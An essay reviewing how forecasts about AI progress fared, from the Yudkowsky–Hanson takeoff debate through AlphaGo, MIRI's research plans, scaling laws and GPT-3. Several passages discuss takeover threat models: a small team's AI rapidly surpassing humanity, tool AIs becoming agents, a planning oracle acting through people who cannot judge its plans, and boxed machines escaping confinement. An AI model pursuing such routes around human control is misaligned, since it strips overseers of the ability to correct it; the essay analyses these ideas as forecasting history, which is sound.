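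Hanson was right that knowledge would matter, but he thought people would have to write it down in logical form. Language models instead learned it from text that people had written for each other. The newest training methods weaken his case a little, because some of what models learn no longer comes from human examples. Developers now also train them on mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer can check, though only after training them on much of the internet.

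**Simplicity and generality.** In 2021 Yudkowsky said that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own was, because simple designs generalised better than he had told Hanson they would. He recalled arguing that people design cars without having a special part of the brain for it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search of the book didn't find this argument, but did find a related claim that a machine able to do biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs. Yudkowsky therefore deserves credit for predicting that one system would be broad, whereas Hanson expected many specialised parts.

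Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson on how simple AI would be, but mainly because Hanson expected even more complexity. Yudkowsky had mocked the hope of getting intelligence from one simple process, and his own 2002 design was far from simple. The comparison also depends on what counts as an insight. The transformer supports Yudkowsky's view, since it was one big insight that takes little space to write down. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as hundreds of small improvements, which supports Hanson's.

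Yudkowsky noted that no two AI projects in 2008 had compatible designs, and concluded that an improvement to one would be of little use to the others. Hanson replied that every new technology starts out in a confusing variety of forms and then settles on a few, after which competitors can copy one another and no one gets far ahead. His forecast was one of the best in the debate. Nearly every leading laboratory now uses some version of the transformer, and by late 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had models of similar strength, with Chinese developers some months behind.

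Several commenters objected that trained models still share very little. Averaging the weights of two networks can combine what they know, but generally only if they had the same starting point and the same early training, and most companies train each new model from scratch. So ideas spread more easily than learned knowledge, which supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. Still, a lead of months in a crowded field is far from a small team in a basement pulling ahead of everyone else. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led early work on training language models from human ratings, wrote that nine people taking over the world with AI looked "even more improbable and crazy" than it had in 2008. He thought the real question was now whether a $10 trillion company could suddenly become a $300 trillion one.

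**Speed and self-improvement.** The decisive part of Yudkowsky's forecast is about machines that can do AI research better than people, and it is only now becoming testable. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* observes that heavy use of AI in AI research has not yet produced the sharp jump in ability that Yudkowsky expects. A critic in the discussion of that piece replied that the jump wasn't due yet, because people still have to check the work and set its direction.

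Expert opinion has moved in both directions. Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual change since Hanson, defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. According to another participant in the same discussion, he now gives that only a 40% chance. But a takeoff that is fast by his definition might still involve several huge companies and take a couple of years, so he could be wrong about the economy and still be right that the takeoff won't come from a small project in a basement.

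### Rival verdicts

Yudkowsky declared a partial victory in October 2017, after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself and used no human games. It played better without the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries. Yudkowsky had told Hanson that "human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and he thought this result supported that view. He also stressed that a single laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simpler program than before and without any self-improvement. Hanson replied that the evidence was very slight, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without much accumulated knowledge.

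Hanson's position in this exchange held up better, though that took a few years to become clear. A computer can play millions of games of Go, and the rules determine who won each one. Most of what people do has no such clear test of success. DeepMind's later program for the video game *StarCraft II* began by imitating human players, and the most general systems learned from human writing.

The argument resumed in 2022 under Garfinkel's essay, in which he had written that Hanson's emphasis on computing and data fitted the previous decade better. Gwern Branwen, the essayist who had championed the scaling hypothesis, was amazed that anyone could think deep learning vindicated Hanson. He saw very simple programs, a few dozen lines long, that solved problems in many fields and replaced the small specialised models Hanson had favoured. He called this a short description of Yudkowsky's views. Most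 of it matches them, but Branwen also listed enormous increases in computing power, which Yudkowsky had specifically said would not be necessary. Garfinkel granted that Hanson had been wrong about Cyc and about the need for many separate modules, but kept his view on computing and data.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concluded that Hanson did "a little better", but allowed that a reader who weighted the topics differently could call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson. A reply beneath it, apparently by Christiano, said that Yudkowsky had an obvious advantage on short timelines and very general designs, and that Hanson had one on the importance of computing, massive investment, and large projects that sell their products to the world. On each point, it judged one man basically right and the other "super wrong". That seems the fairest of the verdicts, with the reservation that Yudkowsky's ranges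 for timelines were very wide in those years. He wrote "I don't know which decade and you don't know either" in a 2013 report reprinted in the book.

Hanson has revised less than Yudkowsky and claimed less. After the 2011 debate he allowed that Cyc still didn't learn fast, and that Lenat might have collected too little knowledge, or the wrong kind. He hasn't moved much on the main question. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints Hanson's later account of the scenario he rejects, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI software and races ahead. In the AI Impacts interview he still held that intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general. That is hard to reconcile with a single model that can draft a contract and debug a program, unless one counts the model's billions of weights as the many tools. That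 reading is possible, but it makes it difficult to say what evidence would have counted against his view.

### The revision about self-improvement

Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario relied on AI improving itself. By 2021 he said he could imagine developers scaling a system past human level without self-improvement or the other "old tricks" he had thought necessary. AI might then stay for a while at levels that were interesting but not superintelligent.

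In June 2022, Nate Soares wrote that the big update of the past decade was that people might "fumble their way" to AI capable of astonishing things before it did much self-improvement. He also wrote that the important lesson had always been that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly leave humans behind, not that people should expect a seed AI, and he thought this lesson was still true. His reasoning is sound, since the conclusion doesn't depend on a hand-designed program, but he oversimplifies the history. The Singularity Institute was asking for money to build a self-improving AI as late as 2006.

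Christiano replied that Soares had conceded the wrong thing. In the older picture, AI progress works like a nuclear chain reaction. Little happens until each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, and then everything happens at once. Christiano thought that technology had passed this point long ago, with people doing most of the work, and that AI would gradually take over their share. He asked why anyone had expected AI to become brilliant at AI research while it was still poor at other jobs. Yudkowsky's old answer was that people are bad programmers because the human brain has no part made for code, and a machine could have one. But the systems that write code learned it from human programmers, use the same tools, and got better at it as they got better at other tasks.

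Soares agreed that he and Yudkowsky had probably failed to distinguish the point at which an AI can usefully improve itself from whatever threshold humans passed and chimpanzees didn't. He now expected a sudden jump when AI passed the second threshold, and thought self-improvement might play little part because a huge opaque network is harder to rewrite than a clean design. The forecast therefore depends much more on the comparison with chimpanzees than it did in 2008.

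A few researchers still defend Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a small team builds superintelligence in a basement. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models will never reach superintelligence but a more brain-like method will. He expects this method to need about one gaming graphics card, even for training. He thinks going from its first impressive results to superintelligence will take between zero and thirty person-years of work, with no self-improvement required. He bases much of this on the small size of the genome and the short evolutionary distance between chimpanzees and humans, so the old objections to those arguments still apply. His low estimate of the computing power required needs separate support, which he draws from his own views about what the brain computes.

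Byrnes answered the objection that somebody would have found such a method by now by pointing to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics that was still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. Researchers proved it with AI in November 2026. This doesn't refute him, because his test for real general intelligence is whether a machine can build a billion-dollar company from scratch with no human help. But his scenario requires language models to stall before they can do that, and they haven't stalled yet. One researcher who discussed the essay with him gave about a 3% chance that a small team would go from unimpressive to superintelligent AI within two weeks, using no more than 32 top-end chips and before any larger group got there.

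## Image recognition, AlphaGo and the first revisions, 2012 to 2018

AlexNet was the first strong evidence that a large neural network could beat methods people had designed by hand. The organisers of the ImageNet contest supplied about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training, then tested each program on new photographs, allowing five guesses at the main object in each. AlexNet missed the right label 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which did no better than the previous year's winner.

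The runner-up's programmers had decided what their program should measure in a picture, such as the direction of the edges around each point, and used a learning method only for the final sorting, while AlexNet learned every step. AlexNet was an old kind of network that applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Researchers had used such networks to read handwritten digits since the late 1980s, but AlexNet had more data and faster hardware. Training it took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton found that removing any of the middle layers made the results worse, and they expected faster chips and more photographs to bring further gains. By 2015 the winning entry's error rate was below 4%, though by then researchers had also found several new ideas for training much deeper networks.

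In 2008 Yudkowsky had imagined someone building a big neural network and nothing happening. A big network had now succeeded at image recognition, in large part because of its size. But naming the object in a photograph is a narrow skill, and a person could accept that neural networks were the best approach to machine vision and still expect machine reasoning to come from another method.

### What Bostrom expected in 2014

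Bostrom published *Superintelligence* less than two years after AlexNet. He described five routes to an intellect far beyond any human's:

- artificial intelligence, meaning software that people write or train;
- whole brain emulation;
- biological enhancement, for example by selecting embryos for intelligence over several generations;
- brain–computer interfaces;
- better networks and organisations, which might make humanity more intelligent as a whole.

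Bostrom thought artificial intelligence might plausibly lead to superintelligence before brain emulation did, but he treated emulation as a serious competitor and spent many pages on it. He gave neural networks a modest place within artificial intelligence. In his history of the field, he described them as one of the methods that revived it after symbolic AI disappointed people, and he then grouped them with other statistical techniques. He explained these techniques as approximations of a perfect reasoner that weighs every hypothesis against the evidence, which no real computer could imitate exactly. Neural networks were one practical approximation among several, and he gave no strong reason to favor them over the others.

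Bostrom's forecast for Go was more specific. Go programs had been improving by about one amateur rank a year, and he wrote that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol twenty months after the book came out. Bostrom had only said what might happen if the trend continued, so the prediction wasn't reckless, but it does show that two years after AlexNet he did not expect deep learning to break the trend.

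One of his warnings has held up better. He worried that research on brain emulation might instead produce "neuromorphic" AI, which uses some of the brain's methods without anyone understanding how the whole system works. He thought this might be the most dangerous kind of machine intelligence. Today's networks borrow too little from the brain to fit the term, but his concern still applies to them because their builders can't explain how they work.

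### Would powerful AI act, or only answer?

Bostrom also sorted future systems by what people would have them do. Part of that discussion responded to an argument by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. In May 2012, Karnofsky published a long essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, explaining why he would not recommend the institute. One of his main objections was that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

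Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, leaving the driver to follow it, ask for another or ignore it. He thought a far more general AI could work in the same way. A tool and an agent would both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. The agent would then carry out that action, while the tool would show people what it had found, including the likely consequences and the main alternatives, and let them decide. Nearly all existing software worked like a tool, so he expected tools to come before agents. He also thought people could use advanced tools to make later systems safer. If so, an institute working on how to give an independent agent the right goals was preparing for a situation that might never arise.

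Yudkowsky answered the following month in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He made roughly these points:

1. Google Maps can afford to be a simple tool because routes are simple. Drivers care about time and distance, and they can check a route by looking at it.
2. A plan to cure a disease or reorganise an economy has millions of consequences. A program that displays such a plan has to choose a few of them to show.
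3. To choose well, it needs a good model of what people care about, and supplying that model is much of the problem the institute was already working on.
4. People may be unable to judge a plan from a mind much better at planning than theirs. If they carry it out anyway, the machine has acted through them.

He added that this kind of system was already called a planning oracle, and that specialists would have to study its dangers like those of any other design.

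The third point now looks wrong in one respect, because language models learned a usable model of what people care about from human writing, without anyone specifying it. This doesn't settle whether such a system is safe, since it could model what people care about without pursuing it. The fourth point still seems logically right to me, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about neural networks or any other method.

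In his book Bostrom distinguished four types of system, which line up with present ones unevenly:

| Type | What it does | Nearest present case |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | A chatbot explaining a clause in a lease |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next | A coding agent that fixes a bug and stops |
| Sovereign | Pursues broad, long-range aims without waiting for commands | None fully; agents that people leave running for long periods come closest |
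| Tool | Works like ordinary software, with no aims of its own | A route planner; people disagree about chatbots |

Bostrom doubted that the tool type would stay safe in a very capable system. Ordinary software is predictable because programmers understand the solution they write. If a program instead searches a huge range of possibilities for anything that meets some test, it may find a solution its users never imagined and would have rejected.

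Karnofsky was right about the order. ChatGPT in 2022 was much closer to his picture than to a seed AI, since it wrote text in a window and people decided what to do with it. He was wrong about how it would work inside. He expected a system that would calculate the best action and then summarise the calculation. A language model produces its answer and any explanation of it in the same way, one token at a time, and the explanation may not match what the network did.

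The Institute was right that a tool could easily be turned into an agent. A programmer can do this to a chatbot by writing a short loop that gives the model a goal and a list of possible actions, such as running a command or opening a web page. The model outputs an action as text, the loop carries it out and adds the result to the conversation, and the process repeats. The same model can therefore serve as an oracle or a genie without any change to its weights. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen had predicted that customers would prefer systems that act, because waiting for human approval is slow. He also argued that acting would help systems learn, because they could seek out the data they needed.

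According to Branwen, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, held a view like Karnofsky's in 2013 and thought it would be easy to confine neural networks to looking things up and answering questions. In 2023 a reader objected to Branwen that language models had still turned out more like oracles than people had imagined, but added that reinforcement learning might change that. Reinforcement learning has since changed this. Developers now use it to train models on long tasks with many actions, and agents are a large part of what they sell.

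Much of the early discussion of oracles also assumed that builders would seal the machine off from the world, with a few trusted people reading its answers. Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, pointed out in a comment on the EA Forum post *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that leading laboratories now train their systems on the whole internet, let anyone talk to them and often let them write and run code without oversight. He rejects the charge that this proves MIRI wrong. He says other people claimed that any competent laboratory would seal its AI off, and MIRI only argued that the seal wouldn't hold. That defence is fair on the narrow point, but early writers gave far more attention to a guard talking to a boxed machine than to a machine with hundreds of millions of users.

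### What AlphaGo added

Chess programs had beaten the best human players since 1997 with rules for judging a position that programmers and chess masters wrote and tuned by hand. Nobody could do this for Go. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, against about 35 in chess, and strong players often choose a move because the shape looks right and can't fully explain why. DeepMind's program got its judgement of shape from training:

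1. A neural network studied about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server and learned to predict the next move. It was right 57% of the time.
2. Versions of this network played one another, and training shifted the weights towards moves that led to wins. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games.
3. A further network learned from such games to estimate, for any position, the chance of winning.
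4. During a match, a search procedure that programmers had written explored the most promising lines of play, using the networks to suggest moves and judge the results.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. DeepMind published the result in January 2016, two months before the match with Lee Sedol. In the second game of that match, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose about one time in 10,000. Commentators first took the move for a mistake, but it turned out to be strong. A program that only imitated its human examples would have been very unlikely to play it.

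People could dismiss AlexNet as an advance in perception alone. AlphaGo was harder to dismiss because its neural networks supplied something people call intuition, in a game that takes experts a lifetime to master. Supporters of other methods could still point out that AlphaGo's search was hand-written and that the networks played much worse without it. So the result was good evidence that learning would be a large part of powerful AI, but weaker evidence that learning would be nearly all of it.

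Yudkowsky reacted at once in a Facebook post in January 2016. He wrote that people occasionally asked him for signs that little time might remain, and that AlphaGo was one, though Deep Blue's victory at chess and self-driving cars had not been. He had told people privately that a neural method playing Go far above the trend would be a warning sign. He also mentioned DeepMind's earlier program that learned dozens of old video games with a single network design. He concluded that human intelligence might be less complicated than it could have been, and that existing methods were touching some of its foundations. He did not conclude that deep learning in particular would be the method to achieve human-level AI.

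That was a large but carefully limited revision of what he had written in 2008. He changed his view of how hard the problem was but did not name the method that would solve it. The post was on Facebook, where few of his later critics would find it.

Yudkowsky also counted AlphaGo's victory as support for his older belief that AI progresses in jumps, as he did again with AlphaGo Zero the following year. Paul Christiano disputed this in September 2021, in a written conversation that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published that autumn. He told Yudkowsky that he was overestimating the size of AlphaGo's jump, and asked whether the arrival of neural networks would stand out on a graph of the strength of chess programs over time. Christiano thought Go had left room for a leap because so few people had worked seriously on Go programs. Chess supports his view, since programmers had been improving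 chess engines for decades and neural networks brought a useful but much smaller gain there. If earlier effort explains the difference, large jumps should be rare in the areas where companies spend the most money.

AlphaGo was also slightly misleading, because it suggested that general AI would come from agents that learn by trial and error in games and simulated worlds. Even someone who learned all they could from it might still have missed language models. DeepMind and OpenAI both put much of their effort into such agents. OpenAI's best-known project of 2018 was a team of programs that played the video game *Dota 2*. Its first GPT model, trained on text, came out the same year and attracted far less attention.

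Few people in or around the field thought that scaling alone was likely to produce general intelligence. One LessWrong member later recalled giving about a 20% chance in 2016 that researchers could get there by enlarging deep learning systems, with no major new ideas. Even then, he expected it to take until after 2035, and he said that academic colleagues discouraged even the 20% estimate. In *Prosaic AI Alignment*, published the same year, Christiano argued that people might well build general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and that safety researchers should plan for it. He made this the centre of his research.

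### MIRI's research plans

MIRI's research plans are better evidence than scattered remarks of what its staff expected, because they show where the institute put its time and money.

MIRI's plan of December 2014, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, was almost entirely mathematical. It covered how an ideal agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved, and how it could trust a more capable successor. Soares explained the approach with chess. In 1950, long before anyone had a strong chess program, Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited power could play perfectly. MIRI wanted to understand safe AI at least that well before anyone built it. The plan did not predict which AI method would succeed, and Soares and Fallenstein could say that the mathematics would apply to any of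 them. But the plan still favored some methods, because a theory of ideal reasoning is more useful to people who design an AI's reasoning themselves than to people who train a network and get whatever reasoning the training produces.

In July 2016, four months after the Lee Sedol match, Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch published *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The paper assumed that advanced AI might resemble the machine learning of the day. It listed eight problems, such as how to make a classifier flag new cases that its training examples don't settle. For example, a program trained only on pictures of wolves on snow and dogs on grass should refer a picture of a dog on snow to a person. MIRI planned for about half of its small research team to spend most of their time on these problems.

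By the middle of 2016, MIRI took machine learning seriously enough to split its staff to prepare for two possible futures. The machine learning programme shrank in 2017 as the researchers who led it left, and MIRI did not rebuild it.

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would change direction and look for new foundations for AI that people could understand and steer from the start, as an alternative to systems trained by gradient descent. It would keep most of the results private. Sabien confirms that MIRI chose secrecy for fear of speeding up dangerous AI.

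MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent was in a sense a return to hand-designed minds. But MIRI would have had little reason to search unless it expected gradient descent to prevail otherwise. Between 2014 and 2018, its staff seem to have come to expect that others would build powerful AI by training networks, though they still thought builders should do something else. At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that the effort had largely failed.

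### A recollection and its correction

By 2023 Yudkowsky was describing modern AI as enormous tables of numbers that might surpass humanity after zero to two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer. Readers who knew only his posts from 2008 wondered what had changed, and Yarrow Bouchard (2023) asked LessWrong in *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?* One answer was AlphaGo, based on a remark by someone who had worked at MIRI that the match had surprised Yudkowsky. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the Facebook post and the plan of 2016.

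In the same question, Bouchard recalled reading a Facebook discussion, some time between 2014 and 2017, in which Yudkowsky doubted that neural networks were the main road to general intelligence. Bouchard thought Yudkowsky had leaned towards symbolic AI instead, but said this part of the memory was less clear.

In later comments on the EA Forum, Bouchard dropped the earlier caution and treated Yudkowsky's preference for symbolic AI as established. Bouchard now described a personal exchange with Yudkowsky, dating it to 2015 or 2016 in one comment and to about 2017 in another. The claim became part of a larger accusation that Yudkowsky had swapped one theory of AI for another without explanation and kept all his conclusions. Bouchard repeated the claim in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, where another participant replied that it looked made up and quoted Yudkowsky's 2008 remark that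 symbolic AI would never produce general intelligence. Bouchard insisted that the exchange had happened. The other participant then asked for the post, and agreed that if Yudkowsky had dismissed deep learning that late, it should count against his record.

Bouchard found the old comments, and on 18 January 2026 added notices to the earlier claims, warning that they had important details wrong and should be treated as unreliable memory. Bouchard also struck out the claims in some places. The notices date the exchanges to between 2016 and 2018 and name Rob Bensinger as the other participant from MIRI. They don't list the mistakes, which Bouchard covered in a separate post along with the recovered comments.

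The claim that Yudkowsky favoured symbolic AI in the mid-2010s therefore has no reliable support, since the original comments are not enough to establish it. It is also hard to reconcile with what he published. He rejected symbolic AI in 2008, and by 2016 he was writing that neural methods had touched the foundations of human intelligence.

Another forum member pointed out that people often use "symbolic AI" to mean everything except deep learning, which makes this kind of mistake easy. Many methods are neither symbolic AI nor deep learning, including evolutionary search and programs that write other programs to fit data, so someone can doubt that deep learning will be enough without believing in hand-written rules.

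Sabien had answered the accusation before the correction, and he did not dispute the memory. He wrote that Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how people would build general AI, that some of his guesses had been wrong, and that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning was "never a crux". "Agnostic" describes Yudkowsky well in 2016 but poorly in 2001, when he thought he had worked out how to build general AI himself.

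Even after the correction, Bouchard's complaint is partly right. Yudkowsky was contemptuous of neural networks in 2008 but saw them as the likely route to advanced AI by the early 2020s, and during those years he never published a full account of what changed his mind. The best evidence of his reasons is a Facebook post and a research plan he wrote with three co-authors, both from 2016.

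## GPT-3, scaling and the forecasts of 2019 to 2021

After AlphaGo, people were unsure whether training could produce nearly all of a general intelligence or only some of its parts. The next strong evidence came from language models. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 surprised readers by writing coherent paragraphs, and the company's researchers set out to measure how much better a larger model would perform.

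### The scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anywhere from 768 weights to 1.5 billion. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. They then measured each model's loss on text it had not seen, and found that if a model had enough text and enough training, they could predict its loss from its size alone:

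*L*(*N*) = (*N*c / *N*)^α

*N* is the number of weights, leaving out those that only store the vocabulary, and α is about 0.076. *N*c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³, and its exact value depends on how the text is divided into tokens. Because α is so small, doubling the number of weights only multiplies the loss by 0.95, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many weights. Similar formulas related the loss to the amount of text and computing.

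For the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, the calculation runs like this:

1. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 117 times as many.
2. The constant cancels when you divide one loss by the other, which leaves 117^−0.076.
3. That comes to about 0.70, so GPT-3's loss should be about 30% lower.
4. In absolute terms the formula gives 2.30 for a model of GPT-2's size and 1.60 for one of GPT-3's. (These use natural logarithms, so each unit is worth about 1.44 bits.) Roughly speaking, the smaller model gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten, and the larger one gives it one in five.

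The 30% is approximate, because the formula assumes more text and longer training than GPT-3 had. But in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI tested the corresponding law for computing power over a further hundredfold increase and found that results departed from it only slightly.

The network's layout made surprisingly little difference. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's layout, which has 48 narrower ones. Yudkowsky had asked in 2008 why a big network should produce intelligence, and nobody could answer by deriving the scaling exponent from a theory of intelligence. OpenAI did not need the answer, because it could measure the trend on small models and use it to judge whether a large one was worth the money.

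The scaling law doesn't predict which abilities a model will have. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Shortly before GPT-3, other researchers had seen a model twice the size of its predecessor gain only 1.5% on this test, and had concluded that ever more hardware and data were "not the path forward". OpenAI put several solved examples before each question, without changing any weights. The examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by about 10, to 86%. Both models' losses fall on the same smooth curve, and the formula for that curve gives no indication that examples would hurt one model and help the other. OpenAI's researchers had thought it plausible that larger models would learn better from examples, but they hadn't estimated how much better.

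The surprise went well beyond people who worried about AI risk. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scaling.

Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any extra computing power to make the model larger. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Their model outperformed GPT-3 at less than half its size.

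### Branwen's case for scale

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen went much further than OpenAI had, arguing that many properties that researchers hoped to get from clever designs appear by themselves once a simple network is large enough and its training data is varied enough. He called this the "blessings of scale".

Branwen's explanation is that networks learn the easiest method that works. A network can store tens of thousands of separate sums, for example, in the space it would need for a general method of adding, so early in training it does better by memorising. But the internet contains far more sums than that, and memorising them all would take up more and more of the network's weights. At some point the general method needs fewer weights, and training favours it. He thought GPT-3 had learned to learn from examples in the same way, because its training text contained so many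 small tasks that a general method for picking up tasks worked better than memorising each one.

In 2002 Yudkowsky mocked imaginary researchers who typed in sums one at a time because they did not understand addition. If Branwen is right, a model given enough sums and training can learn how to add even though nobody on the project understands addition. GPT-3 was incomplete evidence for this, because it could often add three-digit numbers but mostly failed on longer ones.

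Branwen wrote that the benefits of size had continued "to the surprise of most (including myself)". He had expected a model of about 100 billion weights, but thought other companies' results showed that the gains were starting to shrink, so scaling beyond that size might be hard to justify. Instead, each doubling continued to reduce loss by about the same percentage. He later wrote more about why he had been wrong. He noted that GPT-3 had cost only about $5 million and had used about twice as much computing as AlphaGo Zero, so developers could afford to scale a hundred or a thousand times further.

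But he misjudged how people would react to GPT-3. He thought few organisations would change their approach to research because of it and that an arms race was even less likely, but within three years the largest technology companies were in one.

Christiano doubted part of the argument because he thought the sudden jumps in ability that impressed Branwen were mostly artefacts of measurement. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit of a sum right rises smoothly from 50% to 90%. Its chance of getting a whole five-digit answer right then rises from 3% to 59%, which looks like a new ability if the test only marks whole answers. This is a good reason to distrust some of the jumps, but it doesn't help anyone predict when a model will become useful, since users also need whole answers.

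### What MIRI's researchers said at the time

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) came out seven months after GPT-3 and does not mention it. In it, Soares announced that the search for an alternative to gradient descent had largely failed. He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or flaws in the theory. He and Yudkowsky had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon they thought general AI might arrive. GPT-3 may have influenced that judgement, but Soares didn't say so, which makes the update poor evidence on whether deep learning had surprised them. MIRI also reported that its leaders were still pessimistic about most other people's safety proposals, and that its next projects were unlikely to resemble what was popular elsewhere.

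In the autumn of 2021, in one of a series of written conversations that MIRI published, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether GPT-3 supported Christiano's view of AI over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky called GPT-3 "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", meaning the view of Dario Amodei, who had worked on both the scaling law and GPT-3. He thought this view was close to Christiano's, and he credited Amodei because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction.

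But GPT-3 had not convinced Yudkowsky that developers could reach human-level performance by scaling up the same design to 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3. He chose that figure because some forecasters had estimated the size of a human-level network by comparing it with the brain. No developer has announced a network that large, so the literal claim remains untested. Yet models based on the same design have since far surpassed GPT-3, and in 2023 he conceded that stacking layers had worked better than he expected.

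In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky said he had specific ideas for general AI that weren't "just scaling up Stack More Layers", and that these ideas made him distrust estimates based on the brain. He wouldn't explain them, because publishing them would help people build dangerous AI if they were right, and they couldn't support his argument if they were wrong. His refusal was consistent with MIRI's secrecy about its own research, but it meant readers had to accept his conclusion without seeing the reasons. He could at least have published a cryptographic hash of the ideas, which would have let him prove later that he had them in 2021.

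Ngo also asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it became generally intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that none especially came to mind, and that he didn't think the future was predictable in that way, except in rare flashes. That is a fair defence against the charge that he got the sequence of abilities wrong, but it also means he can't claim credit for predicting it.

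They then tried to compare GPT-3 with a person. Ngo suggested someone at the 10th percentile of human intelligence, but Yudkowsky said such a person was far above GPT-3. Ngo proposed an experiment in which the person would study an economics textbook for a month, then answer basic questions about prices and inflation alongside GPT-3. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from a textbook. He said it would be fairer to have the person read a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation and practise writing more of them. He thought GPT-3's fluent sentences about economics had as little to do with scientific talent as a calculator's arithmetic. He added that even a later model that could debate an economics professor competently might only be paraphrasing arguments from the internet. Ngo replied that this made it hard to find a test on which they would disagree.

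Yudkowsky was right that GPT-3 was shallow, and it couldn't do science, but he was too confident about what its shallowness implied. He guessed that gradient descent without much general intelligence would reach its limit somewhere below the ability of the least able people. Models from the same line of research have since gone well past that level. He could answer that those models must have acquired some general intelligence, but then his guess rules out very little, because any system that passes the limit counts as an exception.

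In 2021 he made one concession about timing. He had long held that the gap in intelligence between the village idiot and Einstein was tiny compared with the whole range of possible minds, so AI should cross it quickly. He now said the gap was a little wider than he used to think, because DeepMind's Go programs had taken a couple of years to go from professional strength to beating everyone.

### Christiano's complaint about hindsight

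Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about what GPT-3 meant for the economy. In a conversation with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky said GPT-3 had very few uses because it was "not quite right and not quite complete". He compared it to a self-driving car that can handle 99% of road situations and is therefore worth almost nothing. Christiano thought the main problem was that GPT-3 was still very stupid, and he expected its successors to become steadily more useful as they improved. ChatGPT, released fourteen months after the conversation, was still unreliable, but hundreds of millions of people found uses for it, which fits Christiano's account better.

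AlphaGo caused more irritation. Yudkowsky had repeatedly said that people who expected gradual progress should have been surprised by it, and in comments that November he described someone who believes Hanson in 2008 and gets "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo and GPT-3. Christiano answered that neither had surprised him much, and that GPT-3 was far closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's. He objected to "track records" that people imagine in hindsight, and said that if Yudkowsky wanted credit for understanding AI better than others, he should have made predictions beforehand and should be willing to make some now.

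In the September conversation, Christiano first estimated that AlphaGo had put DeepMind about five years ahead of the previous trend in Go programs. He raised this to about ten years after working through the ratings again. Before DeepMind, programs had gained roughly 200 points a year. DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress in about five. Christiano's revised estimate also allowed for faster hardware and some measurements that overstated the gains. Yudkowsky worried that people could always find a measure afterwards that made a surprise look predictable.

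Yudkowsky had a similar complaint about Christiano. He wanted to see where Christiano had said beforehand that something like GPT-3 would be unsurprising, not just afterwards. Christiano could point to his move from theory to practical machine learning and his years of work on language models. Ngo remembered him being optimistic about language on a visit to OpenAI in the summer of 2018. This is some evidence that he expected the progress, but it isn't a dated forecast with a number.

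Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how to judge predictions. Yudkowsky said that when others insisted something could not happen by 2022, he would answer that it wouldn't surprise him, and that this only expressed his ignorance. Christiano didn't see how to score this. A person who says that almost anything might happen is rarely very wrong, but deserves little credit when one of those things happens. Christiano suggested that they give probabilities for many small questions on which they differed, perhaps 20% against 5%, and count the results.

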